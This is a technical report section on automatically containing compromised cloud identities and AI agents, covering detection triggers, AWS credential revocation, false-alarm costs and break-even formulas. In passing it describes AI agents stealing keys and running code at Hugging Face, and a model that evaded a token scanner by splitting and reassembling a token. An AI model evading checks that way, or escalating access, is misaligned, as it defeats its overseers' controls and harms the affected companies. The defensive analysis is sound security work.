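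Watching an intruder before disabling an identity is safe only where the intruder can reach nothing of value. In a live account, the intruder may use the time to create more identities, and the logs will still show what the remaining ones do after the first is disabled. Some investigators would rather watch for a while, because disabling one identity reveals that somebody has noticed and leaves the intruder's other identities working. This objection has some force, since Brucato and Clark think their intruder's use of 19 identities made tracking harder.

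### Six usable triggers

An event is a usable trigger for automatic containment if it appears in the log early enough for containment to help, rarely occurs in ordinary work, and shows which identity to cut off. Six events meet these conditions reasonably well.

| Class | Trigger | What the program cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| Credential exfiltration | A server's temporary credentials work from an address outside the company's account and its listed networks | That server's sessions |
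| Credential exfiltration | A working key appears in a public bucket, code repository or web page | The key |
| Credential exfiltration | Someone uses a planted credential that no real program needs | The machine or session that held the planted credential |
| Active escalation | An identity gives administrator rights to itself or to a user it has just created | Both identities |
| Active escalation | An identity creates a key for a user with wider permissions than its own | The identity and the new key |
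| Active escalation | An identity changes code that runs under a more powerful role, and that code then creates a key or a user | The identity, the function's role and whatever the code created |

The last trigger is there because of the Sysdig case. The attacker used the stolen user to change the function, which then created the administrator's key under a role that already had administrator rights. A rule that flags identities exceeding their own permissions would have missed this, because the key creation would have looked like one administrator creating a key for another. To catch the escalation, the program has to connect the code change with what the code did next. Sysdig sells rules for suspicious sequences as well as for single events, such as the creation of a key. The single-event rules would have fired here, but they would also fire whenever an engineer created a key for an ordinary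 reason.

The second trigger would have worked earliest. If the victim had regularly scanned its own public buckets, a program could have disabled the key before the intruder found it.

Lee recommends planting many fake credentials because any use of one is strong evidence of an intrusion, with few innocent explanations, whereas the agents' early probes at Hugging Face each looked too minor to escalate. Putting a different one on each machine also shows where the intruder has been. The company's own scanners and curious engineers will occasionally find one, so the program should distinguish reading the file from trying to log in with the credential.

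Other warning signs are too common to justify cutting off an identity. The consultancy FRSecure lists eleven conditions for stopping an agent automatically, including large downloads, the creation of new identities and repeated attempts at a refused action. Several of these are sensible reasons to pause a single agent's task, which causes little disruption. They are weaker reasons to disable a service's identity, because backup programs make large downloads every night and a program with an outdated setting may repeat a refused call for weeks.

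### Innocent events that look the same

If the network team starts routing the cloud servers' traffic through the company's own data centre, every call will reach AWS from an address that the detection program does not recognize. A rule based only on addresses would then cut off every server. To prevent this, the program should check for signs of a route change before it disables anything. After a route change, calls from the old addresses stop and many servers switch to the new one together. If a thief has copied a credential, the server normally keeps using it too, so calls arrive from both the old address and the new one at the same time.

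The second signal has to be independent of the first, meaning that the same innocent event should not cause both. An unknown address and an unfamiliar country do not count as two signals, because a new route can produce both at once. If two signals are independent on harmless activity and have false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, both will fire wrongly at a rate of *f*₁*f*₂. In a hypothetical case where the first signal gives a false alarm in one session per thousand and the second in one per five hundred, both would fire wrongly in one session in 500,000.

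Requiring both signals also means missing more attacks. If the first signal misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 20%, and the misses are independent too, requiring both misses 28%. An alert with only one of the two signals should therefore go to an engineer immediately. How low the combined false-alarm rate must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a later section calculates.

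Blocked attempts can provide the second signal. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone reacting. Many companies treat blocked attempts as routine, and on their own they usually are. The case for containment is much clearer when a server has just been the target of hundreds of them and its credentials then appear elsewhere.

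A deployment pipeline, the software that puts new code into service, creates roles and grants permissions as part of its job, so it can look like an intruder escalating its privileges. The program can check whether the grant matches a change that a colleague has reviewed and accepted. Checking only that the call came from the pipeline is not enough. On 13 July, the agents at Hugging Face used a stolen key to alter a private code repository, open a draft proposal and make the pipeline run their code. Nobody had accepted the proposal, which was later closed, so checking for an accepted change would have distinguished their run from a legitimate deployment.

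Emergency logins are harder to judge. Many companies keep an account with full rights for when the normal login system fails, and an engineer who opens it at night and grants permissions may look like a thief. Locking that engineer out could prolong an outage. The program could accept the login if there is an open incident and a second engineer confirms by telephone. Confirmation in the company's chat would be less reliable, because the Hugging Face agents held several kinds of token for its messaging platform. If the emergency account then creates new keys that are not needed to fix the incident, the program should stop accepting the emergency as an explanation.

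A key found in public may be an example from a manual or an old key that no longer works, so the program should also check whether it belongs to the company and is still active. If both are true, the program should disable the key without waiting for signs of misuse, because anybody may already have copied it. This is the right response even if it interrupts a service, so companies should find out beforehand which services depend on long-lived keys.

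Authorized security tests are the hardest events to tell apart from attacks, because testers deliberately do what intruders do. A company can register each test's identities, targets and hours, and the program can check the register. The program should exempt only the activity listed there. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the 27 June alert to a test, but the agents in a test can still act outside its scope.

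### Credential alerts at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, Uber's system for reconstructing what AI agents do on employees' computers. Over ten months it grew to cover more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. One model screens the sessions, a second investigates the suspicious ones, and analysts review the resulting alerts by hand.

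The system found hundreds of credentials that had accidentally left Uber's network. It soon produced more alerts than people could review, and the credential had often already reached an outside party by the time its alert appeared. Uber then had the credentials replaced. Most of these leaks were presumably careless, such as pasting a password into a prompt, and an AI provider that receives a password is less dangerous than a thief. But Uber could not retrieve the copies, and waiting for manual review only gave them more time to circulate.

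Uber's figures also show why an ordinary alert makes a poor trigger for containment. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were real but not malicious, and came mostly from Uber's own security testers. If every alert had triggered containment, about two in three would have cut off somebody doing nothing malicious. However, Li and colleagues designed these alerts for analysts, and many of the false alarms were cautious referrals of complicated but harmless sessions.

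On a benchmark of 302 tasks, the system flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of the 42 attacks. It caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions, the group closest to active escalation. Five cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they give no reason to let a model's general judgement decide when an identity is escalating.

Uber did better on a narrower question with a much simpler program, which searches each prompt for text shaped like a credential and blocks the prompt before it leaves the computer. Of 212 strings it flagged as credentials, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues do not report how many credentials it missed. Its mistakes also do less harm than mistaken containment, because a wrongly blocked prompt delays an employee briefly and leaves every identity working. The check will not stop an intruder who copies a key with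 a script, so Uber would still need triggers for stolen credentials.

Part of Uber's delay came from collecting the data, since the sensor on each computer runs only once an hour. The time from an event to its containment is

*T* = *c* + *d* + *a* + *x*,

where *c* is the time to collect the record, *d* the time to judge it, *a* the time a person takes to answer and *x* the time to carry out the containment. Automatic containment removes only *a*. With hourly collection, *c* alone averages half an hour if events are spread evenly, which is nearly four times as long as the whole climb to administrator rights in the Sysdig case.

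Even a fast system might have been slightly too late there. Suppose the record of the rewritten function took five minutes to arrive, and judging it and disabling the user took one minute each. The intruder would probably have had the administrator's key by then, because the whole sequence lasted eight minutes and the intruder surveyed the account before rewriting the function. Containment after seven minutes could still have prevented much of what followed if it covered the new key as well as the stolen one.

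## Carrying out containment and undoing it when it was wrong

Suppose an AI agent installs security updates on a company's servers at AWS. It runs on its own server and signs its calls with an access key belonging to a user called `patch-agent`. To change production servers, it takes on a role called `patch-prod`, which a nightly backup job also uses. At 03:05, a detection program finds the key in use from an unknown address while the agent is still using it from the usual one. The company has authorized the program to contain `patch-agent` without human approval. Disabling the key may not be enough, because the thief has had it since 03:01 and may no longer need it.

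### Why disabling the key is not enough

Anyone who holds a user's access key can use it to get temporary credentials. In the AWS security blog guide *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, Kruse warns that replacing the key does not invalidate temporary credentials already obtained with it. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says they last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. If a thief requested credentials at 03:01 with the default lifetime, they would work until 15:01, even if the company disabled the key at 03:05. With the maximum lifetime, they would work until 15:01 the next day.

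AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS cannot recall temporary credentials before they expire, but that it checks the permissions behind them at each request. The company can therefore make the stolen credentials useless by removing those permissions. If the thief obtained credentials for `patch-agent` itself, a policy that denies this user every action is enough.

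If the thief has used the key to take on `patch-prod`, the resulting session has the role's permissions, and a denial attached to `patch-agent` does not affect it. The company has to block that session through the role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that does this by attaching a policy to the role. The policy rejects every session that began before a set time. On its own, the policy also fails to keep the thief out, because a thief with a working key can take on the role again and start a new session after that time.

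### Seven steps for one identity

A full containment of `patch-agent` could run as follows:

1. The program pauses the agent's session, so that the agent does not react to failed calls by looking for another way to continue. This does not slow the thief, so the program starts step 2 at the same moment.
2. It attaches a policy to `patch-agent` that denies every action.
3. It revokes the current sessions of `patch-prod`.
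4. It disables the key, so that the key stays useless after staff lift the denial.
5. It blocks outgoing traffic from the agent's server, except to the tools that investigators need.
6. It saves the user's original settings, the account's logs, the agent's conversation and tool calls, and the server's disk and memory.
7. Staff restore the update service with new credentials.

Step 2 uses an explicit denial because removing the user's permissions may leave some access in place. A storage bucket, for example, can have its own policy that lets `patch-agent` read it. An explicit denial overrides that grant.

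Timing can undermine step 3. AWS says a policy change may take a few minutes to take effect, while the revocation covers only sessions that begin up to about 30 seconds after someone orders it. If the program does both at 03:05, the thief might still take on `patch-prod` at 03:07, after the revocation's cut-off but before the denial on `patch-agent` works everywhere. The program should revoke `patch-prod` sessions again once the log records AWS refusing calls from `patch-agent`. It should also search the log for any user, key or role created in between, since the intruder in the Sysdig case needed only eight minutes to become an administrator.

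AWS provides a ready-made procedure, AWSSupport-ContainIAMPrincipal, for containing an identity. For a user, it saves the original settings, disables the access keys, removes the web console password and attaches a policy that denies access. By default it does a dry run, which only reports the changes it would make, so a program has to turn that option off to contain the user. Each run handles one identity, so `patch-prod` would need a separate run.

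AWS also says that the procedure isolates the identity from network activity, but the listed steps change only keys, passwords, group memberships and policies. None of them would stop a process on the agent's server from sending out files it had already read or using a database password it had found. The company needs step 5 for that. AWS's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* covers a separate procedure that isolates a server and preserves its contents.

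The program that carries out containment is an attractive target for attackers. To run AWS's procedure, it needs permission to write policies for users and roles and to create access keys, and AWS warns that these permissions could lead to privilege escalation. An intruder who took over the program's role could become an administrator. No agent should be able to assume that role, and any use of it outside a recorded incident should alert an engineer immediately.

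### Sparing the backup job

Revoking every session of `patch-prod` also interrupts the backup job. The job can assume the role again and continue if its software supports this. But AWS's command-line tool caches temporary credentials until they expire, so a job that uses it may keep failing until someone clears the cache.

The program could instead deny only the agent's sessions. AWS lets a policy match a session by name, but the caller chooses that name and can change it next time. The source identity is more durable. The caller sets it when assuming a role, nobody can change it during the session, and it carries over if the session assumes another role. If every session the agent starts has the source identity `patch-agent`, one policy can block them all without affecting the backup job.

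The narrow denial works if the thief copied a single session, because that session's label is fixed, but it also stops the agent, which is using the same session. A thief who has the key can start a session under another label unless the role requires the right one. If the role doesn't require it, revoking everything is safer, even though the backup will be late.

Companies can agree beforehand on how much disruption is acceptable. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AWS credentials Remediation Process* tells staff to agree on an approach quickly with the team that runs the service, since retiring credentials immediately will cause downtime. Staff may issue a new key before deleting the old one. If the decision-makers are unavailable, security takes precedence over keeping the service up. Putting security first is sensible for `patch-agent`, because delaying routine updates by several hours harms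 nobody.

### Putting the service back

If someone did steal the key, staff should first find out how. Otherwise the thief may steal the replacement too, as the agents at Hugging Face could have done. Staff should then set up the update service on a clean server, preferably with a role instead of the long-lived key, and leave the old user blocked.

If the alert was false, AWS's procedure can restore the saved settings. It leaves the keys disabled unless staff choose otherwise, and AWS strongly recommends new keys because nobody can verify the integrity of a compromised one. Kruse recommends disabling a key before deleting it so that staff can turn it back on if an application fails unexpectedly. These recommendations are compatible because staff can reactivate the key once they have explained the alert, for example by tracing the unknown address to a new office network. If they can't explain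 it, they can replace the key in a few minutes rather than risk using a compromised one.

The restoration can fail partway and leave the identity in an inconsistent state, so AWS provides instructions for finishing it by hand. Restoring the identity also neither finishes nor reverses the work that was interrupted. If the agent had updated six of ten servers when the program stopped it, the company has two versions in production, and somebody has to decide whether to complete the update or reverse it.

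### Keys that providers find in public

When AWS finds a customer's key in public, it attaches a quarantine policy to the user but leaves the key working. AWS says disabling the key could disrupt production. It then opens a support case and notifies the customer. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (Clark, 2024) gives keys in public GitHub repositories as a common case.

The policy is a list of forbidden actions, which AWS last changed in March 2026. Some entries and omissions matter more than others:

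| The quarantine blocks | The quarantine does not block |
|---|---|
| Starting servers | Shutting servers down |
| Creating users, roles and keys | Taking on an existing role |
| Rewriting a Lambda function | Reading a stored secret |
| Reading or deleting files in S3, AWS's file storage | Deleting a database |

The user still needs permission to take the actions on the right. Under this policy, the compromised user in the Sysdig case could not have rewritten the function that made the intruder an administrator. The intruder could still have tried to assume the account's roles, and a quarantine attached to the user does not carry over to a session in a role. AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraud that runs up charges, which explains why it forbids creating servers but allows deleting a database. The policy can also disrupt production, because a service that used the exposed key to read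 files from S3 or write logs would no longer be able to.

A quarantine can also last for years without anyone disabling the key. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked keys still worked when checked on 10 August. According to ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026), the working keys belonged to 7,590 ordinary users, and 929 of them had AWS's quarantine policy attached. Of those, 112 had the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so the keys' owners had done nothing for about three years.

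About one user in eight was quarantined, but AWS probably detects a larger share of leaked keys. The sample contains only keys that still work, so it leaves out every owner who deleted the key after AWS's warning. Truffle Security also sells tools for finding leaked keys. The result is still good evidence that often nothing more happens after a partial containment and a message. A quarantine could not have restricted the 526 working keys that belonged to companies' root users.

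Since June 2024, Google Cloud has by default disabled service-account keys (keys used by programs) that it detects in public repositories. This protects data better than AWS's quarantine but stops any service that depends on the key. Customers can change the setting so that Google waits for signs of abuse before disabling a key.

When GitHub's secret scanning finds a supported type of credential in a public repository, GitHub informs the issuer, which decides whether to revoke it. GitHub cannot disable another company's key, but it does revoke its own personal access tokens. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026) reports that Hugging Face emails people whose published models or datasets contain a working secret. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's technical chief, says in the same article that a leaked key remains vulnerable until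 someone replaces it. None of these arrangements would help with `patch-agent`, because the thief copied its key without publishing it.

### Microsoft's device isolation

Microsoft's attack disruption, described earlier, can now also cut a compromised computer off from the network. Microsoft published a timeline of a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user had opened a malicious file:

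| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detection programs raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The system decides to isolate the computer | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network | 128 |

The system spent most of the time judging the alerts, then took 26 seconds to cut the connection once it had decided. That time is measured from the first alert, but the attack began earlier. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, which would mean the attacker's code could have been on the computer for up to 55 minutes. A table in the same account puts the start of the attack at about 09:23:20, so the true delay is uncertain.

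Microsoft says it isolates a device only on a high-confidence verdict, at a threshold of 99% precision. At 99% precision, 1,000 isolations would include about 990 compromised devices and 10 healthy ones, though the number of healthy ones could easily range from 4 to 17 by chance. Microsoft does not say how it decided which isolations were warranted, which customers it counted, or how many attacks the system missed.

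Even if the figure is right on average, precision will be lower for a customer with fewer attacks. Suppose one computer in a thousand is compromised and the system misses a tenth of those. To reach 99% precision, it can isolate at most about one in 110,000 healthy computers. At a company with a tenth as many attacks and the same false-alarm rate, precision falls to 91%, or about 90 mistaken isolations in 1,000. A customer could hardly check this for itself, because it would need about 300 isolations in a row without a mistake to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% were wrong.

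The mistakes may also happen at the same time. If a new version of some accounting software resembles an attack, the ten healthy computers could all be in the finance department and lose their connection on the same morning.

Device isolation covers only employees' workstations that run Defender for Endpoint, so it would not have isolated `patch-agent`'s server. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* describes it as a preview feature and reports that isolation ends automatically after a set period unless staff release the device sooner. While isolated, the device stays connected to Microsoft's security services, and customers can exempt other services they need. According to the practitioner Appel, attack disruption as a whole is on by default once a customer has the required products in place.

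Before letting any such program act, a company can run it in audit mode, where it records what it would have cut off but changes nothing. The dry run in AWS's procedure does much the same for a single AWS identity. After a month in audit mode, staff can judge each recorded decision and estimate the false-alarm rate. They can't tell how much damage a mistake would do, because nothing was stopped. Somebody has to revoke the sessions of `patch-prod` to find out which jobs fail without them, ideally in a test account and on a weekday.

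### Challenging or pausing an agent

Weaker warning signs call for a milder response. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), which sets out Google's vision for controlling access by employees and agents, distinguishes a challenge from a containment. A challenge holds an action until the system has more information, such as a written reason, a touch of a physical security key or a manager's approval. A containment revokes some or all access and lasts longer.

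In the paper's main example, an agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. The system checks what the person who prompted the agent is working on and finds no connection to the document. That person must confirm that they intended the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If they fail, and a slower review of their recent activity finds signs of data theft, the system contains them. Some containments end when the person passes a challenge. Before ending others, the security team may interview the person and their manager.

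A challenge to an agent has to reach a human, because an agent cannot touch a security key and would probably give a plausible reason if asked for one. At 03:05, nobody may answer. That does little harm if the system is holding a single odd request, but a challenge would be too weak against the thief of `patch-agent`, who could go on making other calls. Challenges suit ambiguous signs, such as an unusually large download by a known agent, and containment suits the six triggers described earlier.

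The SalesGenie example also raises the question of whom to contain. If planted instructions had misled the agent, the employee would be innocent, and stopping the agent's session would be enough. Valente and Zalewski expect programs to make the vast majority of containment decisions without review. They report no measurements, so it is unknown how often their system would lock out an innocent person.

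OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for long periods and sometimes evaded its restrictions. When a scanner blocked a request because it contained an access token, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step looked acceptable by itself, so the monitor OpenAI uses for its own agents reviews the whole sequence of actions. As an intermediate measure, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user if the model appears to be evading a restriction. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

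OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI reports no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way during the replay. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. This may have been reasonable, but without error rates, outsiders cannot tell how much the tuning reduced protection.

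A mistaken pause does little harm, but pausing works only on sessions that run in the company's own software, so it doesn't stop a thief with a copied key. Also, the user who can resume a paused session is usually the one who wants the task done. For production systems, a second person should release the pause, just as someone other than the task's owner should approve a dangerous change.

### Containment that an attacker provokes

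*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, describes how an attacker could deliberately create enough convincing signs of an attack that an automated system disables the company's own accounts. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a test in which Enriquez built a small company network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder using several of them. Microsoft's attack disruption disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's account, which controls the rest. Nobody could then log in to the network's central directory.

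Better precision would not necessarily have prevented this, because the simulated intruder really was active and a reviewer could count many of those containments as correct. Enriquez objects that the system estimated how likely an attack was without weighing what its combined responses would do to the company. Disabling the accounts the intruder was using was right, but the damage came from disabling everything else too, especially the account that staff would need to reverse the decision.

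This was one laboratory test on a network much smaller than most companies', so it shows that such a lockout can happen but not how often it would. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because even a few more minutes can help an intruder considerably, and that they can exempt particular users, devices and addresses and reverse any action. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, thinks the tools are most valuable to companies with few security staff, but warns that attackers can use a badly configured one to disrupt administrators' accounts and slow the response. Companies with few security staff are probably also the least likely to have configured the tools carefully.

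Containment can also confuse people when no attacker intends it to. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts did not realize that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of an intruder spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. The containment had worked, but a clear label on each action could have prevented the false alarm. AWS's procedure can attach such a label to the identity it contains.

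### Limiting a wrong containment

The most useful way to protect a healthy service is to contain only the smallest thing that will stop the attack. A company can prepare for this by giving each agent its own role. If the backup job had not shared the `patch-prod` role, the program could have revoked it without interrupting anything else.

Automatic expiry limits the damage when nobody is awake to correct a mistake, but it can also let the intruder back in. If the program's denial on `patch-agent` ends after one hour, the thief's temporary credentials from 03:01, which last until 15:01, would start working again at 04:05. Kruse suggests keeping a denial in place for 36 hours, the longest such credentials can last. A disabled key should never be re-enabled automatically, because a copied key remains unsafe however much time passes.

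Revoking role sessions needs no expiry timer. It affects only sessions that began before the cut-off, so legitimate programs can start new ones within about a minute. After twelve hours every older session has expired, and staff can remove the policy at any time. Network isolation is the best candidate for a timer because it cuts off everything on a machine. The containment program should still check for signs of the intruder before it reconnects the machine, and extend the isolation if it finds any.

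### Accounts for the responders

Somebody must still be able to log in after a containment goes wrong, so a company should exempt at least two of its emergency accounts from automatic containment. AWS's procedure for containing a storage bucket lets the customer exempt roles in advance and blocks all other access to the bucket.

Exempt accounts are also the ones an intruder would most like to steal. The company should keep the list very short, exclude every agent from it, and store the credentials offline or on physical security keys. Any login should trigger phone calls to two people, so that a person can decide within minutes whether to contain the account. That delay is acceptable for an account that nobody normally uses.

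An AWS account's root user can serve as the last resort because a denial attached to users or roles does not affect it. For the same reason, the first three steps in the procedure do not work against a stolen root key. Truffle Security advises deleting root access keys, which removes that risk and still leaves the password login for emergencies.

### A cap on containments per hour

A cap stops the program after a set number of containments and leaves any further ones for a person to decide. With a cap of five an hour, the program in Enriquez's test would have disabled five accounts in the first hour and left 13 working. A cap also limits the damage from a faulty detection rule or a routing change that makes every server look stolen.

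The same cap would have helped the intruder in the Sysdig case. Containing the five users and six roles takes eleven actions, so a cap of five would have left six identities available. An intruder who knows about the cap could also use it up by triggering containment of unimportant accounts before touching a valuable one.

The program therefore needs a fallback for when it reaches the limit. It could call an engineer and meanwhile apply a restriction like AWS's quarantine to any further suspicious identity, which would stop the identity from creating users or keys but keep most services running. The company could also exempt its most reliable triggers from the limit. If someone uses a planted credential, for example, there is little reason to leave the machine involved connected just because the program has already disconnected five others.

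The right cap depends on how many identities the company can operate without at once. The cap could count affected services instead, since disabling ten temporary test users may matter less than revoking one role that the payment system uses. A few months in audit mode would show how often harmless activity would have reached the cap.

### Rehearsing the undo

Staff who have never reversed a containment will probably be slow at it when customers are waiting. A rehearsal for `patch-agent` would start with the identity already contained in a test account. An engineer who did not write the procedure would then find out what the program changed, remove the denial, issue a new credential and get the update service working. The company should time the rehearsal until the service works again, because restoring the policy may take two minutes, while finding a job that still uses stored credentials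 may take an hour.

In at least one rehearsal, engineers should assume that the ordinary administrator accounts are disabled. They would have to fetch an emergency credential, log in without the usual system and read the saved settings from the storage bucket where the program put them. This would show, before a real incident, whether the emergency account has permission to read that bucket. Another rehearsal should interrupt the restoration halfway, since AWS warns that this can happen and engineers need to be able to follow its instructions for finishing by hand.

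## Comparing waiting with containing in numbers

At 03:05, the program that watches `patch-agent` can disable the user immediately or wait for an engineer's approval. Disabling the user stops the night's updates unnecessarily if the alert is false, but waiting gives the thief more time if it is real. Whoever pre-authorizes the program has to decide how likely an attack must be before it acts without approval, and a short calculation gives a starting point.

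### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *C* the loss from a wrongful containment, and *D* the extra loss from asking first when the attack is real. Assume for now that the reviewer rejects every false alarm, and that a correct containment itself causes the same loss whether it comes early or late.

Containing at once then has an avoidable cost only if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Asking first has one only if the alert is real, so its expected cost is *pD*. Containing at once is better when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pD*, which rearranges to

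*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

To find *D*, let *L*(*t*) be the loss that an attack has caused by minute *t*. The program would act at minute *t*₁ and the person at minute *t*₂. The person wrongly dismisses a real attack with probability *m*, and the loss then reaches its maximum, *L*max. So

*D* = (1 − *m*)*L*(*t*₂) + *mL*max − *L*(*t*₁).

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed the same kind of test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test compares expected values, using the person's and the machine's chances of a miss and a false alarm, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and the prior probability of a failure. In an attack, the loss also grows while people decide, so the formula for *D* includes both response times.

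### An invented case

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 a minute, up to $600,000. The program acts after 1 minute. A person answers after 30 and misses 20% of real attacks. A wrongful containment costs $20,000. Then

*D* = 0.8 × $300,000 + 0.2 × $600,000 − $10,000 = $350,000,

and the threshold is 20,000 / 370,000, or about 5%. At that level, the company would accept about 17 wrongful containments for each real attack it stopped. Changing one or two inputs moves the threshold a long way:

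| Case | *C* | *D* | Contain at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in 30 minutes, 20% missed | $20,000 | $350,000 | 5% |
| Answer in 3 minutes, 20% missed | $20,000 | $134,000 | 13% |
| Answer in 3 minutes, none missed | $20,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| Answer in 30 minutes, 20% missed, containment stops a production database | $2 million | $350,000 | 85% |

With the three-minute reviewer, delay accounts for $20,000 of *D* and misses for the other $114,000. A company that already gets quick answers should therefore work on making those answers more accurate.

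The threshold also depends on how quickly the damage accumulates. If an intruder did the full $600,000 of damage within eight minutes, the time the Sysdig intruder took to become an administrator, the 30-minute answer would come too late to prevent any of it, and the threshold would fall to 3%. If damage accumulated at $10,000 an hour, closer to the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, the threshold would be 14%, almost entirely because of misses.

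Slow detection also reduces how much quick containment can save. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large cloud provider's systems. One detection method took a median of 3 seconds to find an attack when it processed events as they arrived, and 39 minutes when it processed them hourly. Adding 39 minutes to both response times in the invented case means the program acts after $400,000 has been lost, so *D* falls to $200,000 and the threshold rises to 9%.

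### How likely an alert is to be real

*p* is the trigger's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, and it falls as attacks become rarer. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, tested a monitor that caught 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. When 8.1% of cases are rogue, about 60% of that monitor's alerts are real. At the costs in the invented example, its alerts could justify containment only if at least one case in 300 is an attack.

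The earlier example of two independent signals does better. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves a stolen credential. The first signal catches 90% of thefts and gives a false alarm in one session per thousand, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. When both signals fire, 78% are. That is ample for a $20,000 containment but still short of the 85% needed for the database. If *q* is the share of sessions under attack and *s* the share of attacks that the trigger catches, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

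*f* = *sq* / (1 − *q*) × *D* / *C*.

Here that is about one session in 8,000, a far looser limit than the one in 500,000 that the two signals achieve together.

Uber's alerts may not justify containment, even though analysts judged 34% of them to be real problems, which is enough to pass the same test. Many of the leaks were probably careless, so waiting cost less than it would with a thief. At 34%, asking first is better if *D* is below about $39,000. Precision, whether low or high, is therefore not enough to decide on a trigger without some estimate of the two costs.

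### Assumptions that change the answer

According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents investigate security incidents, experienced analysts recognize about 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Using the middle of each range, instead of assuming that reviewers reject every false alarm, lowers the threshold in the first case from 5.4% to 4.4%, so the assumption matters little.

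Whether a correct containment stays in place matters much more. An engineer who would have dismissed the attack may instead lift the containment. If that happens in 20% of real attacks, containing first protects the company from delay but not from missed attacks. The threshold rises from 5% to 8% for the 30-minute reviewer and from 13% to 56% for the three-minute reviewer. Replacing the key before restoring the service avoids this problem, because the thief's copy stays useless even if the engineer is wrong about the attack.

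The 85% figure for the database applies only if a real attack would force the database offline sooner or later anyway, because the formula compares containing now with containing later. A real attack on the database costs at most $600,000, while stopping the database costs $2 million. If the outage is just as expensive when the attack is real, and the attack wouldn't force one anyway, the company should leave the database running even if it is certain of the attack.

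In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues start with the comparison that the formula omits. In their model, a system responds to an attack only if the damage it could do exceeds the cost of responding. Otherwise, the system just logs the attack. They score illegal administrator access at 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for response. A port scan, in which an intruder looks for open services, scores 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for response, so a scan alone is only logged.

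Lee and colleagues' rule for responding leaves out the probability that the alarm is false, although their total cost includes a penalty for disrupting legitimate activity. A company therefore needs to ask first whether containment would be worth its cost in a real attack, and then whether this alert is likely enough to be real. Lee and colleagues also suggest a practical way to estimate part of *C*, since the disruption from a wrongful containment can cost as much as a denial-of-service attack on the same resource.

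### Why people may demand more certainty

Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a disease they cannot confirm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. The calculated threshold for treatment was usually a disease probability of about 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat a patient below 20–50%. Doctors may consider harm from an unnecessary treatment worse than harm from withholding a necessary one. They may also be unwilling to treat as many healthy people as a 2–3% threshold would require.

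Engineers who choose a trigger by feel may make similar judgements. Microsoft's 99% precision for isolating a device would be the break-even point only if a wrongful isolation cost 99 times as much as asking first, which seems unlikely for one employee's laptop. But Microsoft cannot know every customer's costs or how often each one is attacked, so it has reason to leave a wide margin. Another reason for caution is that staff who see 17 wrongful containments for each correct one may switch the program off, a risk that the cost of a single mistake does not include.

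When a test is available, the medical version uses two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, lets the test decide between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. Asking an engineer is equivalent to the test. In the first invented case, asking reduces the expected loss from a real attack by $240,000 compared with ignoring the alert. If waking an engineer costs $200, asking is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about one in 1,200. The program should log alerts below that probability, ask about those between it and 5%, and contain the rest without asking.

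### Containing narrowly and asking before going wider

Research on automated intrusion response supports acting in stages. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) models a defender who watches alerts and login attempts and updates the probability that an intrusion has begun. The best policy is to act once that probability passes a fixed threshold, which agrees with the formula above.

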